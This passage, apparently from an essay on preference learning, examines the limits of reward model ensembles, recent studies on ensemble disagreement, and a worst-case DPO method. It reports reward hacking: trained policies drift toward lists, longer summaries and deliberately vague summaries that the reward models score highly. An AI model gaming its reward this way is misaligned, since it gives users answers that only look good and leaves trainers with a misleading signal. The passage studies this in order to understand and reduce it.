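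Some failures got past every member of the ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, although lists made up only about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be false. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models all extrapolated in the same wrong way once the answers no longer resembled their training data. A separate language model that had not seen the comparisons also detected more over-optimization than the larger reward model did.

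Newer studies mostly confirm this picture. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten reward models trained on the same data disagreed about identical answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that evaluators with different seeds, or even different underlying models, may still make the same errors on the outputs that optimization leads to. It also cites a 2022 experiment by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, who used disagreement within an ensemble to decide which comparisons to collect next. This worked no better than choosing at random, which is discouraging if we hope to settle what people want by asking them about cases where the models disagree.

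*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case approach to a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Several versions of the language model each imply a score for every answer, and the method uses the lowest. But it treats these scores as estimates of a single true reward, which may not exist if several interpretations of the raters fit equally well.

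An ensemble of reward models may not be a representative sample of the admissible interpretations, so whether its members agree is an unreliable guide to whether a person's preferences are determinate. Two models can disagree because of their random seeds, even when a further question to the rater would settle the matter. Models can also agree on an answer that is determinately wrong. If they all learned from raters who saw the robot from the same angle, they would all score the false grasp as highly as the real one. Neth makes a related point that every proxy in a set can leave out something that matters if nobody can measure it.

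An ensemble would represent the admissible interpretations better if its members used different evidence and made different assumptions about how people go wrong. One might rely on people's choices and another on their considered statements. Changing only the random seed changes neither the evidence nor the assumptions, so five Bradley–Terry models fitted to Mara's thirty choices would all tie reading with scrolling. We couldn't tell from their agreement that another reasonable account of her mistakes puts reading ahead.
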